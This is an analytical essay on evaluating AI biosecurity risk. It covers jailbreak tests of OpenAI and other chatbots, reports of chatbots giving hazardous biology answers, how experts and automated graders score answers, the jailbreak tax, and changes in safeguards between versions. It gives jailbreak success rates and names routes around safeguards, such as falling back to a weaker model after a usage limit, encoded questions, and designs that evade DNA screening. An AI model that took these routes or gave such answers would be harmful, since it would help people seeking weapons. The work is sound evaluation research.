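Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. None of the companies denied in the article that the chatbots wrote the text, whereas Anthropic later disputed the source of some of Pliny's answers. The companies mostly disagreed with the scientists about how much the answers would help an attacker.

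Google said its biology experts had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini conversations and found the information publicly available and harmless. OpenAI gave a similar reply about a doctor in India who had asked ChatGPT for advice. Police accused the doctor of trying to extract a poison for an attack. The information may well have been public in both cases, but a model can still help by finding the right sources, combining them and answering questions about them. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices answered far more virology questions correctly with models than without.

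The argument that the answers were too incomplete to act on is harder to dismiss. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices did not clearly benefit from the models on the main measure, which gives her some support. But an attacker who gets an incomplete answer can ask for the missing part, and a published extract doesn't show whether the chatbot would have supplied it.

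ChatGPT first refused to model how biological material would spread through the air, then did so for pollen over a city. OpenAI said that the conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Pollen is harmless, so the danger depends on how much of the answer would also apply to a pathogen. Some of the seven experts who read the transcripts for The New York Times thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists, but the newspaper's readers can't judge this for themselves.

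Google also said that Esvelt had used an earlier version of Gemini, and that its newest models no longer answered the more serious requests, including the one for the virus protocol. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, developers responded to many of the tests this way. If true, the change helps current users, but a company's determination covers a particular model, and the reply doesn't address whether the earlier model's safeguards were good enough while people were using it. The New York Times also cites a new report that Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology prompts. That is compatible with Google's statement, which covers only the more serious requests.

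Anthropic also said in its defence that its refusal thresholds were already strict, to the point of "accepting some over-refusal". The high refusal rates of several Claude models on BioTIER support this. But even a strict model answers a few dangerous requests, and someone as persistent as Esvelt will probably find some of them.

### NBC News's test of OpenAI models

In October 2025, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) had reported how often its attempts succeeded, which The New York Times did not do. Its reporters tried a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models and asked for help with, among other things, explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons:

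| Model | How people could use it in October 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's flagship | Refused in all 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT's fallback once a user reached a usage limit | Jailbreak worked 49% of the time |
| o4-mini | An older model still available in ChatGPT | Jailbreak worked 93% of the time |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free to download | Jailbreak worked 243 times out of 250 (97.2%) |

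GPT-5's refusals fit SecureBio's findings from before release. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that, with safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in SecureBio's long-form tests and its tests of the model as an agent. But a jailbreak that worked 14 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of failing all 20 of NBC's tests (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so NBC's result doesn't rule out a success rate that high.

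The usage limit makes the result for GPT-5 less reassuring. Free users got ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini, so a user whom GPT-5 refused could keep sending messages until they reached the weaker model. Testing only GPT-5 would have missed this weakness in the product.

The 97.2 percent rate for the downloadable models is the highest but probably matters least, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals anyway. The result for o4-mini is more awkward for OpenAI, which told NBC News that the model had passed its "most rigorous safety program". It doesn't clearly contradict OpenAI's claim that its biological safeguards for o3 and o4-mini blocked 98.7 percent of unsafe conversations, because NBC's questions covered much more than biology, including how to defraud a bank. The article doesn't include separate rates by subject or the reporters'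 criteria for a successful jailbreak.

NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all declined to help with weapons. The reporters presumably chose this jailbreak because it worked on OpenAI's models, so the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Another jailbreak might have produced the opposite result.

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. A jailbreak can therefore succeed nearly every time and still produce answers that would be of little help to an attacker.

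NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited reports of vulnerabilities in August 2025. OpenAI replied that requests for help with mass harm break its rules, that it might ban people who make them repeatedly and that it is always refining its models. NBC News quotes no objection from OpenAI to the figures. In *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, Abdullahi (2025) saw a worrying gap between OpenAI's stated safety goals and how its models performed. That seems fair for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which people could use through ChatGPT. But OpenAI also relies on account bans, and NBC News doesn't say whether the company flagged or suspended any of the accounts used in the tests.

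### Real users' requests to ChatGPT

According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of users around the world, rather than testers, had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that ChatGPT had given instructions at a high-school level. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they were made since that summer, so it is unclear what period the count covers.

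Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which US law did not require.

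The Decoder also reports that OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. OpenAI's explanation in the system card was more guarded. The company said it treated the model as High mainly to prepare for future updates, and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Accurate answers that a high-school student could follow would be closer to such evidence, though they wouldn't show that a student could carry out the work. If OpenAI lowered the rating after finding such answers, it should explain why.

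A tester decides what to ask and how often, and can count the refusals. This is observation of use instead, because the users chose the questions, OpenAI's detection systems affected which ones anyone noticed, and the newspaper's sources chose what to describe. Any request the detection systems missed probably isn't among the hundreds. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) that automated systems flag conversations and trained staff then read them in context. Staff ban users for serious enough violations, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Its practice the previous summer may have been different.

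The number also includes everyone who asked, whether or not they got a dangerous answer. Nobody seems to know what most of them wanted. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* mentions similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls it unclear whether those users meant harm or were only testing the chatbots' limits.

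A large advantage of observation is that it shows how the released product responded to ordinary users. OpenAI also deserves some credit for finding these people and banning them. Whether it acted in time probably depends on what they wanted to make. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect an attacker to need a lot of help to make a biological weapon, so a ban after a few answers could still stop the project, but a few accurate answers might be enough to make a poison.

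Developers can publish such observations themselves. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked several scientists whose research could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, and it didn't name the scientists, their institutions, their countries or the pathogens. Two former US officials reviewed the report before publication and found it worrying, but Volz doesn't say whether they saw the conversations.

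### Why a transcript can't give a rate

A genuine transcript proves that a product gave a certain answer at least once. It can't show how often the answer occurs, because scientists and reporters rarely publish their failed attempts. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 200. Someone who sends 500 requests then has about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. The published conversation would look just as alarming as one from a chatbot that gives dangerous answers to half of all requests. The rarer failure can still cause harm, since an attacker can also send 500 requests, but the attacker would have to avoid a ban for much longer.

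It is also hard to tell who else could have got the same answer. Esvelt is a scientist and often writes to chatbots as one, and he knows which follow-up questions to ask and which answers are wrong. A novice might word the question badly and get a worse answer, or get a good one and fail to recognise it.

The effect of the instructions is even harder to establish, because almost nobody tries them out. Esvelt went further than most in 2023, when he asked ChatGPT how to assemble a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting. This showed that an expert could get the materials, but not that someone without his training could get or assemble them.

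### The case for withholding details

Esvelt and other scientists worry that press coverage could guide attackers, but also hope it will push companies to make their products safer. NBC News withheld its jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several models. These are good reasons to withhold details, since an article that repeated a recipe in full would do more harm than the conversation it warned about. Relman's confidentiality agreement, however, protects the company's reputation as well as the public, because it hides which company made the chatbot.

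Because the details are withheld, readers also can't tell whether an answer was accurate, whether an ordinary search would have found it, or whether a later update blocked it. They therefore can't verify either Google's claim that Esvelt's conversations contained only harmless, public information or Esvelt's view that they were dangerous.

A claim that nobody can check can also become exaggerated as others repeat it. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that experts had judged some of the answers accurate. CybersecAsia wrote that hundreds of users had asked and that ChatGPT had provided "detailed, workable answers", without the word "some". *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the answers as "verified as accurate". The entry is labelled "AI generated" and cites no published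 verification.

Reporters could publish more details without helping an attacker, including the model's name and version, the date, and the number of conversations and refusals. NBC News printed some of these while keeping its jailbreak secret. Reporters could give the full transcripts to a government body such as UK AISI, which could repeat the requests on the current product and report how often they still worked.

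## How experts and automated graders judge hazardous outputs

When scientists and AI companies disagree about whether a published conversation is dangerous, they are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the model's answer is accurate or complete, whether the person who asked could act on it, whether it adds anything to what a search would have found, or whether it helps novices as well as experts.

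Suppose the owner of an old piano asks a chatbot how to tune it. The chatbot explains which strings to tune first and how to listen for beats, the slow pulsing of two notes that are slightly out of tune with each other. Everything it writes is correct, but it leaves out how to settle each tuning pin so that the string holds its pitch. The owner has never learned to hear beats and can't do much with the answer. A free manual that is easy to find online explains all of this, including how to settle the pins. A professional tuner who had forgotten the order of the strings would save a few minutes and barely notice the missing step.

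This answer would get full marks for accuracy but would fail if graded on whether it would get the piano in tune. Accuracy is the only one of the five questions whose answer doesn't depend on who is asking and what else they have.

Anthropic ran a trial in which people wrote virology protocols with or without a model's help. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki entry on the model of that name, protocols written with its help averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people who had only the internet. Mythos Preview clearly helped more than the internet alone, but if a "critical" failure is one that would stop the work, the average protocol would still have failed.

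The Wall Street Journal's sources commented on the accuracy and ease of use of ChatGPT's replies on poisons and biological weapons. The Decoder considers it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

### The seven experts and the companies

The New York Times showed the scientists' transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the chatbots' strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security US laboratory, said the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. In his view, experienced people may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one.

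Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, stressed hands-on skill. He compared viruses to fine clocks and asked whether an amateur could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. The article doesn't say whether he was one of the seven. He sounds more relaxed than Kuhn, but his comparison is about novices, while Kuhn was talking about experts. Palacios was also worried about AI in the hands of experienced people, so the two hardly disagree.

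Google's biologists called the information in Kevin Esvelt's Gemini conversations public and harmless. By calling it public, they answered the question of whether it could be found by searching. That is compatible with Hanke calling a plan realistic, because a realistic plan may also be publicly available. It fits less well with Hanke's word "creative", which suggests that the chatbot did more than copy. But the newspaper doesn't say which chatbot's strategies Hanke meant, so he and Google's biologists may have been judging different conversations.

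Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford was addressing the questions about completeness and usability when she distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act. Kuhn could accept her point and still think a skilled biologist would fill in the gaps.

The accounts conflict more directly over ChatGPT's conversation about dispersing material from the air. The newspaper gives it as an example of the logistical advice that Kuhn thought could help skilled biologists, while OpenAI said it did not meaningfully increase "someone's ability" to cause harm. The two views are hard to reconcile unless "someone" means a novice or Kuhn had only a slight benefit in mind. OpenAI may well have meant novices, since its High threshold in biology concerns them, but it didn't say so in its reply.

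Neither side's judgments are easy to check. The New York Times reports no scores or written criteria, and its experts read conversations that other scientists had picked out as alarming. Google's biologists assessed their employer's product, and the article gives only their conclusion.

### Help for people who are already skilled

Graders who consider only novices would miss the danger of a model helping skilled people. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still decided that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it found this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. The scientists Anthropic blocked in September were also skilled users. There were five such cases, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*.

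The company had also asked its own expert graders about skilled users. Their median uplift score for Mythos Preview was 2 out of 4, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the system card. They thought the model saved experts time but was poor at judging which plans were feasible. Two chemical weapons specialists similarly found the model useful but incapable of novel insights, according to *Section 2*, a companion page to the summary. An outside expert could agree with all of this and still be alarmed by the transcripts, because a model can help an attacker just by saving them time.

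These panels are small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic assessment, estimates that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. With three graders, the median is the middle grader's score. The critique also criticizes Anthropic for not asking third parties to verify its claims about the threshold for novel weapons.

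### A fair way to grade an answer

A better procedure would start with a written rubric that lists each of the five questions separately and explains what earns each score. Without a rubric, some graders will score accuracy while others score how alarming the answer sounds.

Graders also shouldn't know whether an answer came from a chatbot, a textbook or a person with a search engine, since an expert who expects chatbot answers to be dangerous will probably judge some of them that way. The organisers can mix in harmless controls, such as answers on safe subjects written in the same confident style, or answers that a specialist has deliberately made unworkable. If graders rate these as dangerous, they are reacting to the tone or the subject.

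To find out what a model adds, evaluators should have someone with the intended user's skills write an answer in the same amount of time, using only the internet. Graders should then score both answers without knowing which is which. This would be a good test of Google's claim that Esvelt's information was public.

The choice of baseline has changed conclusions before. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents "widely accessible". RAND later ran an exercise that included an internet-only group and found no significant uplift.

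Several graders should score each answer because, as the Virology Capabilities Test showed, one expert can easily be wrong even in their own field.

The organisers should then report how well the graders agreed. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because graders who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

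A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research. Suppose two graders each call 10 percent of answers dangerous and give the same verdict on 90 percent of them. Two people who chose their 10 percent at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, because most of the 90 percent agreement would be expected by chance.

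The best-known published cases meet only some of these conditions:

| Case | What it did well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times' panel | Seven expert graders | No reported rubric, controls, internet-only answers or measure of agreement |
| NBC News' test of gpt-oss-120b | The expert considered both the single steps and the whole plan | One expert, ten answers |
| Anthropic's weapon-acquisition trials | Expert graders, a detailed rubric and an internet-only group | Anthropic was testing its own model |
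| BioTIER | Harmless prompts, a fixed grading rule and a jury of three | The jurors were AI models and did not check accuracy |

Anthropic's trials come closest, although the experts graded plans that people wrote with Claude's help, not Claude's answers. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic published after the Fable 5 dispute also puts added value first, but it applies only to hacking.

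### What automated graders count as success

A red-team test can produce thousands of answers, too many for experts to read, so most testers use software to grade them. The simplest programs search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count any answer without one as a successful attack. Other testers give a general chat model a rubric, or train a classifier on answers that people have labelled.

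Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading it can be to judge a jailbreak by counting refusals. They tried to reproduce a jailbreak whose inventors claimed a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4. The published example had looked like real instructions because it was only an extract. When they ran the attack and read the full answers, most were vacuous or incoherent. These were empty jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives no useful help.

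They then hired five people to rate 1,361 answers, took the median rating for each and put the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale. Four graders that used language models overrated them by between 0.15 and 0.35. The team's own rubric, StrongREJECT, was off by only about 0.01. It uses this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

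A refusal gets 0. Any other answer gets the average of its scores for being specific and convincing, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

This was a large improvement, but the piano answer would score close to 1. The instructions to the grading model, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), tell it to mention errors in its reasoning, but they don't ask for a score for accuracy. They also tell it to choose the higher score when in doubt. A detailed, confident but wrong answer could therefore score very high.

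StrongREJECT can't measure added value either, because it deliberately uses questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish. Its total budget for human ratings was $2,500, or about 37 cents a rating, which is too little to pay for much of a virologist's time.

By 2026, testers could choose among several graders, and their choice could determine the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six common ones and noted that they "encode different definitions of jailbreak success". *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated graders with the majority votes of human graders on 596 answers. A trained classifier caught 97.4 percent of the harmful answers, and 83.5 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models wrongly flagged few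 answers, but they caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful ones, depending on the model.

Suppose people had judged 300 of the 596 answers harmful, an attack success rate of about 50 percent. The classifier would have flagged about 350, or 59 percent. The chat model that caught the most harmful answers would have produced a rate between 35 and 40 percent, and the one that caught the fewest only 3 or 4 percent. A developer and an outside tester using different graders could therefore publish very different rates for the same answers.

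Automated graders can also undercount successful attacks. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts and counted 494 successful attacks, while the grader had counted 402. Most of the answers were difficult for the grader to classify, including 341 on which it had given conflicting verdicts in repeated runs. On those 341, its agreement with the person was no better than chance (kappa 0.01). Only one person did the labelling, so some labels may be wrong.

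Some studies report almost perfect agreement. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence against jailbreaks, three human experts agreed at a rate of 0.991, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at 0.983. The researchers sampled answers at random, and most were probably clear-cut, so these results are no reason to expect similar agreement on a long virology protocol with one subtle error.

### The jailbreak tax

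Souly and colleagues attributed the empty answers to a surprising side effect of jailbreaks, which is that those that got past a model's refusals also tended to make it less capable. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) named and measured this loss. The tax is the share of the model's normal usefulness that is lost in attempts where the jailbreak works. If a model normally answers 80 percent of maths questions correctly but only 60 percent when jailbroken, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25 percent. Because the questions have known answers, researchers can calculate the tax without relying on a grader's opinion.

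Jailbreaks can make a model perform worse, which helps developers because an attacker who gets past the safeguards is left with a weaker model. But newer models seem to lose much less performance. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost only 7.7 percent. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and weaker models often fail because they can't decode it. The strongest attack, which was automated, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2 percent.

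The researchers work at Anthropic, which would have benefited from the opposite result. They recommend that developers stop relying on the tax to argue that a model is safe. Their finding fits what outside testers saw in jailbroken versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer work. Across all the models, they reduced performance by 21.8 percent on the question set that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0 percent on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average. Severe misuse would probably resemble the agent's task more than a set of questions.

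The multiple-choice format could also understate how much jailbreaks impair a model, since an impaired model can still guess correctly. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result. This is a sensible way to estimate the most an attacker could get, but a real attacker has no answer key and wouldn't know which of the ten had worked best.

### Intern-BioBreaker and the missing laboratory test

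Laboratory experiments can settle some questions about accuracy that graders can answer only with estimates. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, published by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in July 2026, appears to report such an experiment. The Shanghai laboratory had trained a model called Intern-BioBreaker to write jailbreaks for biology requests, and according to the abstract, designs from the jailbroken models "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings".

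The rest of the paper doesn't support that claim. In the section on laboratory results, the researchers write that, for safety reasons, they "did not proceed with the actual physical synthesis" of the hazardous proteins. They describe how a laboratory would make and check the proteins, and argue that the methods are well established. They don't report making a harmless protein as a substitute, which could have tested part of the process safely.

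GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each produced DNA designs for proteins from two viruses. The designs were checked only with software, which predicted that they would largely preserve the proteins' structure and that a standard database search would not recognise the designs. This is a reason for concern about DNA screening, but nobody showed that the designs would produce working proteins or get past a real supplier's checks, and producing a single viral protein is far short of producing a working virus.

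In another case study, software predicted that two of GPT-5.5's altered influenza sequences might be more infectious than the originals. One check counted a sequence as potentially pathogenic if it closely resembled a known dangerous strain, so even a barely altered copy would pass.

The study's jailbreak results depend on an automated grader, GPT-4o. Intern-BioBreaker had up to 18 attempts at each task, and a task counted as a success if GPT-4o judged any of the answers dangerous. On 100 specialised biology tasks, Intern-BioBreaker succeeded on 60 percent against GPT-5.5 and 26 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. On a broader set of 200 tasks, its success rate was 100 percent against ten of the 14 models tested.

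This rule magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 18 harmless answers about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The real error rate was probably lower, since Claude's results would otherwise have been worse. But Claude may also have refused more often, which would have left GPT-4o less to misjudge. The paper reports no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and those of human experts.

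The grading criteria were better than a search for refusals because GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer contained practical details that could materially help someone cause harm. But GPT-4o may not know enough biology to judge this, since it scored about as low as a typical virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The researchers also describe how the models guided a "novice" with no background in biology to a complete plan. The researchers simulated this novice, so the exchange shows what the models would explain, but not whether a real novice could follow the plan.

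## Whether the outside test examined the system the developer assessed

Even if every expert agrees that a chatbot's answer was accurate and dangerous, the developer can reply that the answer came from a different system than the one it assessed. The developer may be right, and outsiders often can't tell, because few testers record enough detail about the system they tested.

A model's name covers more than one set of weights. Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude uses a snapshot (one fixed version of the weights) along with a system prompt, classifiers, rules for routing some requests to other models, a reasoning setting and a set of tools. These vary with the product, the type of account and the date. A change in any one of them can make two accurate test results look contradictory.

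### One name, several systems

The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes a notice about the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls came after the model's training data ended, so two testers asking about them, one with the notice and one without, could get opposite answers from the same weights. An instruction about dangerous subjects could likewise change which requests the model refuses.

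The reasoning setting can differ even within one developer's report. OpenAI says in its August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but the safety scores don't cover an outsider's jailbreak of Sol at maximum effort. OpenAI also ran the hacking tests on near-final versions of the August models, so even its own rating relies on models slightly different from the ones it released. The difference is probably small, because OpenAI says it added no training designed to improve hacking before the launch.

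Sometimes it is unclear which model an outside group tested. SecureBio found that a model's refusals had declined, but it called the model GPT-5.5 in its paper and GPT-5.5 Pro in its blog post. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computing power used in parallel on each answer, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the safety results for one as strong evidence about the other.

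The safeguards a tester encounters can also depend on the account. OpenAI gives vetted users help with hacking that it blocks for everyone else, and it may move an account to stricter blocking once it reaches certain risk thresholds. A tester who sends hundreds of hacking requests from one account could therefore end up testing stronger safeguards than a new customer would encounter. If the tester recorded the order of the requests, this might be visible as a refusal rate that rises during the test.

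### The two scores for o3

The best-known case of a developer and an outside tester assessing different versions of a model concerns OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very difficult maths problems. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 percent, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. People were already questioning OpenAI's score because the company had paid for FrontierMath's development.

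Both the model and the benchmark had changed between the two tests. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, notes that OpenAI's score came from a pre-release version and that the benchmark had a different number of problems by April. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

The testing conditions may also have differed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online commentary from before o3's release, notes that the smaller o3-mini scored 20 percent with eight tries and 32 percent with a Python tool. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much such help o3 had received in December.

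To find out how much each change mattered, someone would have to run both versions of o3 on both sets of problems with the same tools. Outsiders couldn't do that because OpenAI never released the December version. Both scores may well be accurate, but the higher one was a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

For a safety determination, it matters which version was stronger. If OpenAI had found the more capable version of o3 to be below a threshold, releasing a weaker one would add some safety margin. With Claude Mythos Preview, the later version was stronger. After publishing its first tests, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) with the same name, which completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks. The Decoder's earlier report that no model could finish the second simulation was true of the models UK AISI had tested by then,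 but was no longer true of Mythos Preview.

Developers also update released products without renaming them. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about gore, the original GPT-5.5 Instant avoided disallowed content 60.4 percent of the time. This rose to 79.7 percent after a May update and 82.7 percent after a June update. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of older ones, so an older model's score in a new system card may differ from its score at launch. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed two October 2026 updates involving GPT-6 Luna.

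### Which model answered

When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that users get a notice, but a screenshot can easily leave it out, which made Pliny's screenshots harder to assess. SecurityWeek doesn't report which model wrote the answers that Anthropic said were not Fable 5's, or how Anthropic knew.

Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests to Fable 5. The classifiers pass 90 of them to Opus 4.8, which answers 18, and Fable 5 answers four of the other ten. The product has answered 22 percent of the requests, which is the right figure for how often a customer gets dangerous help. But the four answers from Fable 5 itself are better evidence about Anthropic's claim that the classifiers keep Fable 5's strongest abilities out of reach.

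In a capability test, routing can make a model look weaker than it is. If Opus 4.8 handles most of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, a tester who attributes the results to Fable 5 will underestimate Fable 5.

The date of a test also matters. A tester who tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 in July and failed would not have disproved Amazon's finding, because Anthropic had added a classifier against the technique by then.

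### The GPT-5.5 fix that UK AISI could not verify

Invited testers can also receive the wrong system. UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours but couldn't check OpenAI's subsequent fixes because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue in the version provided".

The Decoder reported that the fault was in the deployed version, which means customers might have had faulty safeguards. OpenAI's wording suggests that the fault was only in the version it gave the institute. In that case, customers may never have used the faulty version. OpenAI's account is probably the better one to follow because it is the more direct source, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the fault was.

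OpenAI also says that its launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes those campaigns separately from UK AISI's test and doesn't say whether it tried the institute's jailbreak again. The jailbreak is therefore good evidence that an earlier set of safeguards was weak, but it doesn't show that the released product had the same weakness. The system card has no independent evidence that OpenAI had fixed it.

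In other tests the mismatch is deliberate. For earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public prototypes and switched off some protections so that the institute could examine the others.

### BioTIER's results in May and July

SecureBio measured how much safeguards can change in a few weeks. On 2 July 2026, it repeated its BioTIER refusal test on four models that it had tested in May, with the same prompts and the same grading:

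| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In May, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts was about 22 percentage points higher than Gemini's. By July, Gemini's was about 21 points higher than GPT-5.5's. A May ranking of the two models would have been out of date by then, although both models still had the same names.

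Gemini's improvement seems to have come from a filter outside the model. According to *BioTIER*, none of Gemini's refusals in May came from the API itself, while almost all did in July. When the API refuses, the service returns a code showing that it refused or filtered the request. Google could have added such a filter without changing the model's weights, though it might have changed both.

SecureBio wrote in its blog post that scores change "from one day to the next". The published comparison covers only two dates several weeks apart, so it can't show whether Gemini's refusals rose overnight or gradually.

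The declines for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 could be due to a fault, or their developers could have loosened a filter on purpose to reduce false alarms. BioTIER's harmless prompts are little help in checking this, because both models were already answering nearly all of them in May.

### Telling drift from noise

A change between two dates can also be chance, because a model may answer a request on one attempt and refuse it on the next. Suppose a tester sends 100 requests to a model in May and the model refuses 60. In July it refuses 75. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

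√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.065

The difference of 0.15 is about 2.3 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. It becomes more likely if the tester compares 20 models and reports only the one that changed most, because at least one of 20 unchanged models would show such a gap about a third of the time.

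This calculation treats the two sets of requests as unrelated. If the tester used the same 100 requests both times, comparing the two results for each request gives better evidence. For example, 15 requests might have changed from an answer to a refusal and none the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 tries. If instead 27 requests changed to a refusal and 12 changed to an answer, refusals would still rise by 15, but the evidence would be much weaker.

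If the repeated answers vary independently, sending each request ten times on each date cuts the standard error by a factor of about three, and the same 15-point difference becomes about seven standard errors. Repeated runs on the same day also show how much the score varies when the system presumably hasn't changed. If two runs on one afternoon differ by 12 points, a 15-point gap between May and July is weak evidence that the system changed.

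SecureBio ran each dangerous prompt ten times, which gave it 3,980 answers per model on each date. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for any of the three large changes. The smallest, Grok's 12-point decline, was about 12 standard errors if the answers were independent.

But a large change can have a cause other than the safeguards, and more runs won't reveal it, so a tester also needs controls that stay fixed. SecureBio counted an empty response as a refusal if it couldn't recover any reasoning from the model, so a fault that made Gemini's API return blank responses would have looked like stricter safeguards. The same fault would probably have affected the 144 harmless prompts, but none of the four models' scores on those prompts moved by more than about 2 points.

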